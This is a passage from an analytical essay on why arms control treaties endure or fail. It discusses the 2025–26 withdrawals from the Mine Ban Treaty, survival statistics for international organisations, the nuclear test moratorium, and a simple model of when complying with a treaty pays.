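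### Returning to a weapon they had destroyed

Finland and Poland had each destroyed about a million mines by 2016, so leaving the treaty did not immediately rearm them with mines. In March 2026, days after its exit, Poland announced a plan to acquire 14.7 million, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. That would be one of the largest stockpiles in the world, and more than ten times the one Poland had destroyed. Geekweek Interia's *Miny przeciwpiechotne wracają. Firma z Bydgoszczy chce ich produkować miliony* reported that Poland was still consulting manufacturers in July. Polish production could begin at the end of 2026. Finland first planned to start production in 2027 and now says 2028, about two years after leaving the treaty.

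Because the treaty bans possession as well as use, it delayed withdrawing states for longer than the six-month notice period alone would have. Part of that delay was also due to peacetime purchasing, since antipersonnel mines are simple enough that Ukraine, under attack, has been making them with 3D printers and dropping them from drones.

### The rule for states at war

Article 20 of the Mine Ban Treaty lets a party leave on six months' notice if it gives "a full explanation of the reasons". An earlier draft allowed withdrawal only in response to "extraordinary events", as the chemical convention does, but the negotiators removed this condition, and the treaty does not require the reasons to be good ones. However, if a state is engaged in an armed conflict when the six months end, its withdrawal does not take effect until the conflict is over.

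Negotiators wanted the ban to apply above all in wartime, when governments are most tempted to lay mines. But the rule also gives a government that fears war a reason to leave early. Under an ordinary exit clause, it could wait until an attack seemed likely and then give notice. Under Article 20, an attack during the six-month notice period keeps it in the treaty for the whole war. If Russia had invaded Estonia on 26 December 2025, one day before the end of its notice, Estonia would have remained bound. Since nobody can reliably predict a war six months ahead, a worried government has to give notice while it still feels fairly safe.

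ICDS thinks this rule partly explains why the five states left when they did, because they had seen that Ukraine could not withdraw. The Finnish prime minister's remark about preparing before there was an immediate threat fits this explanation. However, the five left only three years after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so the rule was probably not their main motive.

### Ukraine's claimed suspension

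Ukraine joined the treaty in 2005. After the 2022 invasion, reports appeared that its forces were using antipersonnel mines. In 2024 Ukraine told the other parties that it was complying fully and that prosecutors were investigating alleged uses. Like the Soviet leadership with its germ weapons, the government did not claim a right to do what the treaty forbids. Later that year it broke the treaty by accepting antipersonnel mines from the United States.

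In July 2025 Ukraine notified the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty's operation until the end of the war. Article 20 does not provide for suspension. Ukraine could have given notice of withdrawal, as Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) explains, but the withdrawal would not have taken effect while the fighting continued. Nor could Ukraine justify the suspension by citing a Russian breach, because Russia is not a party to the treaty.

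Ukraine relied instead on the rule about changed circumstances in Article 62 of the Vienna Convention. When it signed the Mine Ban Treaty in 1999, Russia, the United States and Britain had already assured it, in the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, that they would not use force against it. Ukraine argues that nobody could have foreseen Russia's invasion.

Ukraine's argument from changed circumstances is hard to reconcile with a treaty written for wars. The invasion made Ukraine's promise far harder to keep, but Article 62 of the Vienna Convention requires the obligation itself to have changed radically. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines adds that Article 73 rules out the argument during armed conflict. That seems too strong, since Article 73 only leaves open questions arising from the outbreak of hostilities. The better objection is that the ban would mostly bind countries at peace if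 any invaded country could suspend it.

The other parties agreed with the campaign's conclusion. Meeting in Geneva in December 2025 without Ukraine, they declared that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation" and asked Ukraine to keep working with them, but they imposed no penalty. The wartime rule has formally held, so Ukraine is still a party and must destroy its stocks and clear its land. The rule has not stopped Ukraine from making and using mines, but it has led to an open legal dispute over a practice that was previously denied.

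### A cascade or a local response?

So far, only countries near the Russian border have withdrawn, as we would expect if the withdrawals are a local response to the war. If they are instead the start of a cascade, in which each withdrawal makes the next easier, countries farther from Russia should follow.

At the start of 2025 the treaty had 164 parties, and eight of them had a land border with Russia (two of these only with its exclave of Kaliningrad). Five of the eight have left, and a sixth, Ukraine, says it has suspended the treaty. Norway has stayed and urged the others to reconsider. Belarus, Russia's ally, has also stayed. None of the other 156 parties has left. Eritrea announced in July 2023 that it would withdraw, after other parties found it in breach for not reporting on mine clearance, but it reversed that decision within three months.

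The pattern does not rule out that withdrawals spread from one country to another within the region. Lithuania had already left one weapons treaty, and the four governments that acted together shared criticism that might have deterred any one of them alone. But a citizens' initiative in Finland was calling for withdrawal in November 2024, before the four had said anything, so Finland was not simply copying them. We would need to study a larger set of treaties to tell whether withdrawals generally spread between countries.

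Three countries joined over the same period, which brought the total to 162. The Marshall Islands and Tonga joined in 2025, the first new members since 2017. Neither had much use for mines, and the Marshall Islands has no army or land border and relies on the United States for its defence. Lebanon is better evidence of support for the treaty because it joined during a conflict, even though both its neighbours, Israel and Syria, are outside the treaty. The treaty has bound Lebanon since 1 November 2026, according to Humanity & Inclusion, a charity that helps mine victims. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Lebanon Joins Global Anti-Landmine Treaty* presents this as proof that the stigma against mines continues to grow, but one country is limited evidence for that.

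Sean Watts, the West Point law professor who wrote the Lieber Institute's analysis, thinks such withdrawals are a normal part of the law of war. In his view, states agree to restraints that suit their circumstances and may lawfully leave when their circumstances change. This is a fair defence of the five, who gave notice, explained themselves and left on the dates the treaty set. It is less reassuring to the remaining members, who had thought of the ban as permanent. At their December meeting they expressed only "regret", which New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, called too weak.

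Most of the worrying signs do not show up in a count of the treaty's members. In December 2025 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a new policy that lets commanders use antipersonnel mines anywhere in the world. According to the 2026 Monitor, quoted in Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge*, American forces may have scattered mines in Iran in March 2026, though the evidence concerns anti-vehicle mines. Thailand and Cambodia are both parties to the treaty, but Thailand accuses Cambodia of laying antipersonnel mines along their border, which Cambodia denies. The campaign's list of countries outside the treaty that make antipersonnel mines, or keep the option of making them, grew from 12 to 15 in a year.

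These events suggest that the norm is weakening in places where Russia's war is not the reason. But nearly all the parties still have no mines, and only Russia's neighbours have left the treaty. The membership record therefore fits better with the view that the withdrawals are a local response to Russia, though the last one took effect only in February 2026. Polish officials have talked of exporting mines to allies, which may soon test this view. Twenty-six of NATO's 32 members are still in the treaty and would have to break it or leave to acquire Polish mines.

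## Whether legal barriers weaken as they age

No member left the Mine Ban Treaty for more than 26 years, and then five left in under two months. Russia's war explains much of this, but the treaty's age may also have contributed. As a ban ages, the people who negotiated it retire, the technology gets cheaper, and fewer voters remember why anyone wanted the ban. It is equally plausible that age strengthens a ban, because after a few decades governments have scrapped their stocks and written the rule into national law. Data on how long international institutions last can help decide between these views, although they cover arms treaties rather poorly.

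### What a constant risk looks like

A treaty's hazard rate is the chance that, if it is in force at the start of a year, it ends during that year. If the rate stays at 1 per cent a year, the treaty has about a 61 per cent chance of lasting 50 years (0.99^50). At 2 per cent a year, the chance is about 36 per cent.

| Hazard rate per year | Still standing after 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | 100 years |
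|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 93% | 84% | 70% | 50% |
| 1% | 90% | 78% | 61% | 37% |
| 2% | 82% | 60% | 36% | 13% |

Legal barriers weaken with age if their chance of ending in a given year rises as they get older, and they become entrenched if that chance falls. If the chance is constant, a treaty that reaches its fiftieth year is as likely to end that year as it was in its first. At a constant 2 per cent a year, most treaties would still end within a century, and historians might well blame age, though age had nothing to do with it. A long list of ended treaties is therefore no evidence that treaties weaken with age.

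### How long international organisations last

Nobody seems to have published a full survival analysis of arms treaties, but political scientists have done one for international organisations. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2020), in *What kills international organisations?*, examined 561 organisations that governments created between 1815 and 2006, each with a charter, at least three member states and its own permanent staff. By 2016, 216 (about 39 per cent) had ended. Those had lasted 23 years on average, which understates how long organisations typically last because it excludes the ones that still exist.

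At first glance, the evidence suggests that organisations become more entrenched as they age. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that an organisation's chances of survival drop sharply over its first three decades, then more slowly, and level off at about 50 years.

But a constant hazard rate would produce much of this pattern. At 2 per cent a year, 45 of 100 organisations would end in the first 30 years and only 18 in the next 20, partly because fewer remain. Only the near-complete levelling after 50 years clearly points to a falling rate, and that levelling is hard to measure because few organisations are old enough. Governments founded only 24 before 1900, and 11 of those still existed in 2015. Comparing young and old organisations during the same crisis gives mixed results. Between 1939 and 1949, organisations less than ten years old ended at about twice the overall rate, but between 1914 and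 1923 they did no worse than the rest.

Old treaties may also look sturdier simply because the weaker ones have gone. Suppose that half of 100 treaties have a constant 5 per cent risk of failing each year, and the other half a constant 0.5 per cent. The average risk starts at 2.75 per cent. After 50 years, about 4 of the fragile treaties and 39 of the solid ones remain, and the average risk is 0.9 per cent. It has fallen by two-thirds, although no treaty has become safer. In that case, an old treaty is probably a strong one, but governments cannot expect a weak treaty to grow stronger with age.

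External shocks matter more than age. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni identified periods of upheaval, including both world wars and the end of the Cold War, in which 18 to 35 per cent of existing organisations ended per decade. In calmer periods, 0 to 19 per cent did. The highest rate, 35 per cent for 1914–1923, is about 4 per cent a year.

A record of few treaty endings is hard to interpret if the risk changes over time. Suppose a treaty has a 0.5 per cent chance of ending in each calm year and a 4 per cent chance in each year of a bad decade. Of 100 treaties, about 18 would end during 40 calm years, and about 27 of the remaining 82 would end in the bad decade that followed. An estimate of the annual risk made in year 40 would be less than half the average for all 50 years.

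Organisations with many members last longer, possibly because a single country's crisis does less damage to them. It may also be that states join organisations that already work. Security organisations are more than twice as likely to end as technical ones, such as those that set postal rules or weights and measures. A treaty like the Chemical Weapons Convention has many members but deals with security, and the published results do not show which effect is stronger.

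### Whether one exit brings down the rest

von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, looked at 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014. They counted 136 deaths, or 0.7 per cent of all the years that the organisations existed, which is why the table above includes that rate. Their figure is lower than the one implied by Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data partly because they treat an organisation as alive if another one takes over its work. For a ban on a dangerous technology that seems the better rule, since what matters is whether the restraint continues.

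They found that a withdrawal does not on average make an organisation more likely to end. Several withdrawals in one year had no clear effect either, but that estimate is imprecise because few organisations lost a large share of their members at once. Only 7 per cent of the organisations that ended did so after a withdrawal, and in 40 per cent of withdrawals the state later rejoined.

When a founding member announces its exit, however, the organisation is about five times as likely to end in the following year, according to an estimate by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas with a margin of error from roughly 1.4 to 20 times. They also warn that an exit may be a symptom of an organisation's decline rather than its cause. In the early 1980s, new technology reduced the demand for tin, which made it very difficult for the International Tin Council to support the price. The United States and Brazil,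 both founders, declined to sign the next agreement in 1982. The council ended in 1990, and it would probably have failed even if they had stayed.

These results are mildly reassuring about the Mine Ban Treaty, which still has 162 parties. They don't apply to the treaties between the United States and Russia, because the data exclude two-party agreements, which end when either party leaves. START and New START also both ended by expiring, whereas only four of the several hundred organisations in these datasets ended because a founding treaty expired.

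### Existing on paper

Some organisations keep operating but make no progress on their mandates. The political scientist Julia Gray calls them zombies. In her study of international economic organisations since 1950, about 52 per cent were functioning, nearly 38 per cent were zombies and 10 per cent were essentially dead. If something similar holds for arms control, the low rate at which treaties formally end could hide a high rate at which states stop observing them. In a policy brief of August 2026, Gray proposes measuring an organisation's vitality by comparing its meetings and activities with its past record. The OPCW planned to pause operations in December for lack of money, so this measure might show a decline that its membership figures do not.

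Arms agreements often have no organisation that meets to oversee them. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) reviewed 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 in an Uppsala University database. Nearly 40 per cent had no oversight, not even a duty to consult. Governments concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

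The analysis came out of a two-day research sprint, so its figures are provisional. Some of the coding is questionable. Wan and colleagues list the SALT talks among the sources of independent inspection, although each side checked those agreements with its own satellites. Their figures also cover how many verified agreements governments sign, not how well existing ones hold. Wan and colleagues say agreements without enforcement have nothing to slow their collapse, but they do not compare how long agreements with and without oversight lasted. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, has been in force for half a century.

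The record of large treaties gives a rough idea of how often they end. The Montreal Protocol, the NPT, the two conventions on chemical and biological weapons and the Mine Ban Treaty have been in force for a combined total of about 200 years, and none has ended. This record is still consistent with a substantial risk. If each treaty had a 1.5 per cent chance of ending each year, there would be a 5 per cent chance of seeing no endings in 200 years, and fewer than half of such treaties would last 50 years. The real uncertainty is larger because these five treaties are famous partly because they lasted.

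The data do not support the idea that legal barriers generally become more fragile with age. The rate at which organisations end appears to fall as they get older, though the reasons may have little to do with ageing. Too few large arms treaties have ended to tell whether the same is true of them.

### What could weaken a barrier

As technology gets cheaper, more states become able to break a ban. Suppose that each state able to make a weapon has a 0.5 per cent chance of starting to do so in a given year. With two such states, the chance that at least one starts is about 1 per cent. With 20, it is nearly 10 per cent, even though no individual state is more likely to start than before. Forecasters in the 1960s reasoned this way about nuclear weapons, and were wrong because most states that could build a bomb did not want one. Cost matters most for a weapon that many governments would buy if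 it were easy to get.

Rules can also become outdated when their wording describes a particular technology. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has compared outdated treaties to space junk, still in orbit but no longer useful. For example, a 1907 declaration forbids dropping explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature". It was to apply until the end of the next Hague peace conference, which never took place, so it has never expired. The United States and Britain are still parties to it. The declaration applies only in wars where every belligerent has joined it, and air forces have ignored it for over a century.

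Diplomats probably worry most about unpunished violations. Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn argued in *Why international norms disappear sometimes* (2011) that norms break down when some states violate them without punishment and others follow. Iraq's gas attacks in the 1980s fit the first part of this account, since Iraq moved from mustard gas to nerve agents while the Security Council did very little. But other countries did not take up gas warfare, and within ten years governments had agreed on a much stronger treaty. An unpunished violation can tempt other states to abandon a norm, but it can also frighten them into strengthening it.

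The Soviet biological programme suggests that other governments must also know about a violation before it weakens a legal barrier. The programme was an enormous violation that drew no penalty, yet no one is known to have started a programme because of it. Concealment delays punishment, but it also keeps other governments from copying the violation. Most governments did not know about the Soviet programme while it was secret, and by the time Russia publicly admitted it in 1992, the Soviet Union had collapsed.

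It is plausible that bans weaken as people forget the harm that prompted them, but this is very hard to test. A successful ban removes the suffering that led people to demand it, so each generation has less reason to think the ban necessary. The officers who took over Japan's navy had never accepted the case for the Washington treaty, so Japan's exit from it is not a clear example of forgetting. Some regimes try to preserve the memory. The United Nations holds a day against nuclear tests every 29 August, the date the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk closed in 1991. In 2026 the General Assembly heard from a woman who attributes five generations of illness in her family to the first atomic test. Nobody has shown how much such ceremonies influence governments.

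### What could strengthen it

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni describes three ways in which institutions become harder to abandon. Governments and companies adjust their plans to the rules (adaptation), staff become better at their work (learning), and other institutions build their own practices around the institution (coordination). Chemical companies adapted to the Montreal Protocol by converting their plants. The IAEA learned from its experience in Iraq to look for undeclared material. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is an example of coordination because exporters make the IAEA's safeguards a condition for sales.

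National law adds a political step to leaving a treaty. A president may be able to send a withdrawal notice alone, but if parliament has made producing the weapon a crime, companies cannot legally produce it until parliament changes the law. This gives opponents a second chance to object. The obstacle is modest when most of parliament agrees with the government, as in the countries that left the Mine Ban Treaty.

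Destroyed stocks and closed factories delay even a determined government's return to the weapon. The length of the delay depends on the technology available when the country leaves the regime, so this barrier can shrink without anyone noticing. In 2000, a country that had scrapped its mines would have needed a factory to replace them, but Ukraine has since made some with 3D printers.

Skills can disappear as well. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that designing nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by working with experienced colleagues and cannot fully write down. If designers stopped working for long enough, the world might partly "uninvent" the bomb. Some evidence for this comes from the United States, which had great difficulty in the 2000s making a warhead material code-named Fogbank, because it had kept few records of the process and most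 of the people who had made it in the 1980s were gone. It succeeded after spending several years and a good deal of money. Loss of knowledge seems to delay a rich country rather than stop it, and the fear of losing knowledge can become an argument for returning to the weapon.

Habit may be the strongest of these barriers. After several decades, army officers train without the banned weapon, write plans that do not need it and stop thinking of it as an option, much as Price described with gas. An observer cannot easily distinguish a government that has stopped considering a weapon from one that considers it every year and decides against it, because both behave the same way until circumstances change.

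All of these except habit make it harder to return to a weapon, but they don't reduce the desire for it. They also apply mainly to bans. Under a numerical limit such as New START, each side keeps its factories, designers and war plans, so another ten years of compliance does little to make leaving harder.

### When governments argue about a norm

Whether open disagreement weakens a rule depends on what governments are disputing. In *Things We Lost in the Fire* (2020), Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann distinguish disputes about how a norm applies from disputes about whether it is valid. Governments that argue over how to apply a rule to a difficult case still accept the rule, and may even clarify it. The rule is at risk of weakening when some governments say it is wrong and others begin to agree.

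When Ukraine claimed that it could suspend the Mine Ban Treaty during an invasion, it disputed how the treaty applies. It did not say that antipersonnel mines are ordinary weapons that every army should have, and the other parties responded by stating more clearly what the treaty requires. The governments that withdrew came closer to rejecting the norm, because they said their armies needed the freedom to choose such weapons, though they presented this as a response to an unusual threat. Governments rarely announce that a humanitarian rule is worthless, so it can be difficult to tell a dispute about application from a rejection of the norm when the distinction would be most useful.

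The distinction also fails to cover violations that a government denies. Syria, for example, denied using sarin and never argued that it was entitled to. A government that denies a violation concedes that the rule is valid, but the rule would not protect anyone if many states secretly broke it while praising it in public.

### A nuclear test ban that never entered into force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which forbids all nuclear explosions, is still not in force 30 years after its adoption. If legal barriers depended mainly on legal force, nuclear testing should have resumed long ago.

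A 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, and the nuclear powers then tested underground. Negotiations in Geneva on a complete ban ended in August 1996 without the required consensus. The UN General Assembly adopted the text by a vote the following month (IPPNW, *30 years later*, 2026). The vote bypassed the states that were blocking the treaty, but the treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named countries with nuclear weapons or the technical basis for them ratify it.

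Nine of the 44 have either not ratified the treaty or revoked their ratification. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Russia ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023 to match the American position. In total, 188 states have signed and 179 have ratified, most recently Tonga in July 2026.

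Countries carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1996, when the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature, and fewer than 12 in the 30 years since. India, Pakistan and North Korea, the three nuclear-armed states that never signed, carried out all of the confirmed tests after the treaty opened. North Korea's most recent test was in 2017.

The signatories still have some legal duties. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat the treaty's purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to join, and a nuclear test would surely defeat that purpose. But the first Trump administration said that the United States would not seek ratification, so American lawyers could argue that the duty has lapsed. In practice, the restraint depends on voluntary moratoria that each government can end at any time.

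Self-interest explains part of this restraint. The United States has conducted more than half of all nuclear tests and has used the results to build computer models of its weapons. If everyone resumed testing, countries with less data, such as China, would probably learn more than the United States would. The heads of the American weapons laboratories have also reported for many years that they do not need explosive tests to keep existing warheads reliable. Strange, the sceptic about regimes, would say that the moratorium has lasted because it has involved little sacrifice.

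But the norm against testing also seems to restrain states. When the United States accused China and Russia of secret tests, both denied it instead of pointing out that the treaty is not in force. India and Pakistan each announced a moratorium after their 1998 tests and have kept it, although neither had signed the treaty and both could have improved their designs by testing again. The international criticism and sanctions that followed those tests gave them reason to stop, and there would have been less of both if other countries had regarded testing as normal.

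The moratorium's most serious trouble began on 30 October 2025, when President Trump said he had ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was not clear what he meant. Lewis and Stein (2025) point out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy is responsible for testing warheads, and constantly does so without causing nuclear explosions. Some people thought Trump meant missile tests, and later statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not settle the question.

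In early 2026 the United States alleged that China had conducted a very small nuclear test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. According to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the seismic data are inconclusive. A small nuclear explosion is hard to distinguish from an earthquake or a chemical blast, and a state can muffle it by setting it off in a large underground cavity, so that less of the shock reaches the rock. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick 2026) describes an American experiment with ordinary explosives meant to make such tests easier to detect.

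Because the test-ban treaty is not in force, states cannot request an on-site inspection of Lop Nur, and the test-ban organisation in Vienna can only collect measurements. Robert Floyd, its head, told the newspaper Kommersant in November 2026 that the organisation's monitoring network is more than 90 per cent complete and that Russia still runs the 32 stations on its territory, the last of which entered service shortly after Russia revoked its ratification. He spoke during an exercise in Namibia where about 250 experts, including Russians, were rehearsing inspections they are not yet allowed to make. The network also faces money problems, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026).

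As of late November 2026, none of the five nuclear-weapon states is known to have resumed explosive testing. In Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's terms, the United States is still disputing how the norm against testing applies. Trump justified testing by claiming that other countries were already doing it, and did not say that nuclear tests are acceptable in general.

The promises depend on each other. Russia says it will not test unless the United States or another country does. Digi24's *Avertismentul Moscovei privind testele nucleare* reports that Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's envoy in Vienna, called on the nuclear powers in November to strictly observe their moratoria. He also said that it would be "too optimistic" to rule out new tests and that Russia would respond to one with proportionate countermeasures. The risk of a breakdown in any given year can therefore stay very low for 30 years and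 then rise steeply after a single explosion, or even after an accusation of testing that enough people in Washington believe.

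## Which features separate regimes that lasted from those that ended

The moratorium on nuclear tests has held for decades without a treaty in force, while New START, which had detailed rules and inspections, ended after 15 years. Treaties and inspections alone therefore do not explain how long restraint lasts. The main cases also differ in the conditions negotiators faced, such as how useful the technology was and who else had it.

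| Treaty | In force | Value to users | Substitutes | Capable states covered | Great-power agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Since 1989 | Commercial | Good for most uses | All | Yes |
| Chemical convention | Since 1997 | Low for most armies | Conventional weapons | Nearly all | Yes |
| Biological convention | Since 1975 | Low for most, high for the Soviet Union | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Nearly all | Yes |
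| NPT | Since 1970 | High for threatened states | A nuclear-armed ally, for some | Not India, Israel or Pakistan | Yes; the five keep their own weapons |
| Mine Ban Treaty | Since 1999; five left in 2025–26 | Modest, higher near Russia | Anti-vehicle mines, artillery, drones | Not the United States, Russia or China | No |
| Washington | 1923–1936 | High | Cruisers and aircraft | The five main navies | Until Japan rejected the ratio |
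| ABM | 1972–2002 | Low at first, then rising | More offensive missiles | Both superpowers | Until the United States wanted defences |
| INF | 1988–2019 | High for Russia by 2007 | Missiles on ships and aircraft | Not China | Until Russia cheated |
| New START | 2011–2026 | High | Few | Not China | Until the war in Ukraine |

Other differences come from what the negotiators wrote into each treaty, or left out.

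| Treaty | Verification | Cost of staying outside | Revision | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | National reports, checked against the air | Lost trade and funding | Two-thirds vote can tighten limits | One year's notice, after four years |
| Chemical convention | International inspectors | Some lost trade | Chemical lists can change without ratification | 90 days, with reasons |
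| Biological convention | None | Very little | Consensus in practice | Three months, with reasons |
| NPT | IAEA inspectors | Less nuclear trade | IAEA Board can strengthen inspections | Three months, with reasons |
| Mine Ban Treaty | Mostly campaigners | Criticism | Amendments bind only those that accept them | Six months, longer in war |
| Washington | Spies and newspapers | None | New conference | Two years, ending it for all |
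| ABM | Satellites | Two-party treaty | Both must agree | Six months, with reasons |
| INF | Inspectors until 2001 | Two-party treaty | Both must agree | Six months, with reasons |
| New START | Inspectors until 2020 | Two-party treaty | Both must agree | Three months, with reasons; fixed term |

Nine cases cannot separate the effects of eight features, especially when the features occur together. Bans with many members appear to last and limits between rivals appear to end, but the four treaties that ended all had few parties, all limited weapons that the parties might use against each other, and none penalised outsiders.

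### When compliance pays

A simple model shows which features ought to matter. Suppose two rival states agree not to build a weapon. While both keep the agreement, each gets a payoff of *R* a year. A state that cheats gets a higher payoff, *T*, each year until the other detects the cheating after *k* years. The agreement then collapses, and each gets *P* a year, which is less than *R*. A government's patience, *d*, is the weight, between 0 and 1, that it gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's.

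A government that complies forever gets *R* + *dR* + *d*²*R* + …, which adds up to

*R* / (1 − *d*).

If it cheats, it gets *T* for *k* years and *P* after that, which adds up to

[*T*(1 − *d*^*k*) + *P* *d*^*k*] / (1 − *d*).

Compliance pays if the total from complying is at least as large as the total from cheating. Rearranging gives

*d*^*k* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*).

The right side is the yearly gain from cheating divided by the drop in payoff when the cheater is caught. If *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the gain is 2 and the drop is 4, so the ratio is 0.5. When detection takes one year, a government complies if it values next year at least half as much as this year. When detection takes three years, it must value next year at least 0.79 times as much as this year, because 0.79³ is about 0.5.

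If the weapon is decisive, so that *T* is 21, the ratio becomes 18/20. The government then needs a patience of 0.9 even if detection takes only one year, and 0.97 if it takes three. Quick detection can therefore fail to protect a treaty if the forbidden weapon is valuable enough. By contrast, some governments would gain nothing from the weapon even if nobody ever found out. This is probably true of most members of the biological convention, which would explain why they comply without inspectors.

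A treaty also becomes fragile when a government expects to do tolerably well without it. If *P* rises from 1 to 2.5 in the first example, the patience required with one-year detection rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If *P* rises above *R*, no amount of patience is enough, but the government has no need to cheat because it can leave, as the United States left the ABM Treaty once President Bush's administration expected to do better without it.

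If everyone expects a treaty to collapse, that expectation alone makes it harder to keep. Suppose a government thinks the treaty has only an 80 per cent chance of surviving each year, whatever the government itself does. It should then multiply its patience, the weight it gives next year's benefits relative to this year's, by 0.8. A government with a patience of 0.95 will act as if it had 0.76, which is too little for compliance when detection takes three years.

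The model has only two states and assumes that the other state responds as soon as it detects cheating. In a treaty with 190 members, one violation does not normally end everyone else's restraint, so the violator's payoff does not drop unless the other members act to lower it.

### What happens after detection

The American strategist Fred Iklé argued in his 1961 article "After Detection—What?" that only the political and military consequences of a detected violation determine whether the violator gains. *Challenging the Arms Control Mythology* (2026), the National Institute for Public Policy's record of a symposium held mainly by sceptics of arms control, applies this argument to the INF Treaty. Christopher Ford, an official in the first Trump administration, complained that the United States withdrew more than ten years after Russia first tested its banned missile in 2008.

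*k* was 11 years, counted from those tests to the withdrawal. With the payoffs from the first example, Russia would have needed a patience of 0.94 to comply, but 0.89 would have been enough if the United States had left when it publicly accused Russia in 2014. Ford also says France and Germany were slow to accept that Russia had cheated, because they feared admitting it would end the treaty. They faced a dilemma because ending the treaty was the main available punishment and would hurt Europe as well as Russia.

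Susan Koch, a former American arms control official, told the same symposium about four violations: German rearmament after the First World War, the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, Iraq's weapons programmes after 1991, and North Korea's nuclear programme. Only the radar case ended well. In the others, she said, the violator generally cared much more about keeping the weapons than the enforcing governments cared about removing them. All four cases involve violations, so they cannot show how often the fear of a response prevents one. Her explanation also fits the CFC-11 case, in which the Chinese government had little reason to protect small foam factories and closed them fairly quickly.

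### Why states refuse better verification

In the model, more inspection always helps because it detects cheating sooner. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why governments nevertheless often refuse inspections. Inspectors who visit a base to look for banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. An agreement therefore needs inspections that reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit the information than keep the deal.

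Suppose a government needs a 70 per cent chance of detecting a violation each year before it will trust its rival. If the rival can accept only inspections that give a 50 per cent chance, because anything more would expose its defences, the two cannot make a deal, even if both prefer restraint to an arms race and neither plans to cheat.

Coe and Vaynman think this happened to Iraq. By 1996 it had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, although it planned to resume them after sanctions ended. The office that had hidden the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and inspectors wanted access to his palaces. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. American officials took his obstruction of inspections as evidence of hidden weapons, but he also had good reason to fear for his life.

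The same problem helps explain what the interwar naval treaties covered. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could reveal a large violation in time. Armies and air forces were much harder to check, because governments could call up reservists and convert civilian aircraft. Britain opposed inspections of these forces partly because they would reveal how low its stocks of war material had fallen. The Washington treaty's lack of inspectors was therefore less of a weakness than it seems from the table, at least for battleships.

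Negotiators can sometimes find a less revealing method of verification. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections almost anywhere in the Soviet Union under the INF Treaty, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The final treaty allowed narrower checks, including a sensor at a factory gate that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Another solution is an international inspectorate that reports only whether a state is complying, but the inspected state must trust the inspectors to keep everything else secret.

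How much inspection a treaty needs also depends on what it allows. According to Coe and Vaynman, a country skilled in nuclear technology needs closer monitoring under a ban than under a limit of 100 weapons, because the first few secret weapons change the military balance more when there are no others. A ban therefore makes cheating more rewarding, although it also makes cheating easier to prove.

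New monitoring technology can make an agreement easier or harder to accept. Satellites made the Soviet-American agreements of 1972 possible by letting each side count the other's launchers without sending inspectors. But *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) warns that small satellites and artificial intelligence can improve espionage along with monitoring, which makes an agreement riskier. All this is better evidence about which treaties governments sign than about how long those treaties last.

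### Research on institutional design

*Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020) tested whether the design of international organisations affects their survival. Its sample covered 150 organisations from 1815 to 2014, of which 36 had died, 16 had been replaced by new organisations and 9 had become part of existing ones. The estimates imply that having more than 50 permanent staff reduces an organisation's risk of death in any year by roughly 77 to 90 per cent, but only four organisations of that size died, so the true figure could be quite different.

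Staff can find compromises between members, look for new donors or take on new tasks when the old ones run out. But governments also give more staff to organisations they value, and those would probably last longer anyway. Exact staff numbers were also available for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the other 50 had failed. Debre and Dijkstra coded an organisation as small if they found no sign in the literature that it had a sizeable staff, so some failed organisations may count as small only because they left few records.

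Debre and Dijkstra found that whether an organisation's rules allowed withdrawal or amendment had no detectable effect on its survival. This is surprising because negotiators include such clauses to help agreements survive change. However, only about a quarter of the organisations lacked each kind of clause, which leaves few cases for comparison. Debre and Dijkstra also suggest that flexibility may matter more for treaties than for organisations. Compared with organisations that required consensus, those that used majority voting were more likely to die in their first ten years or so, but less likely to die afterwards.

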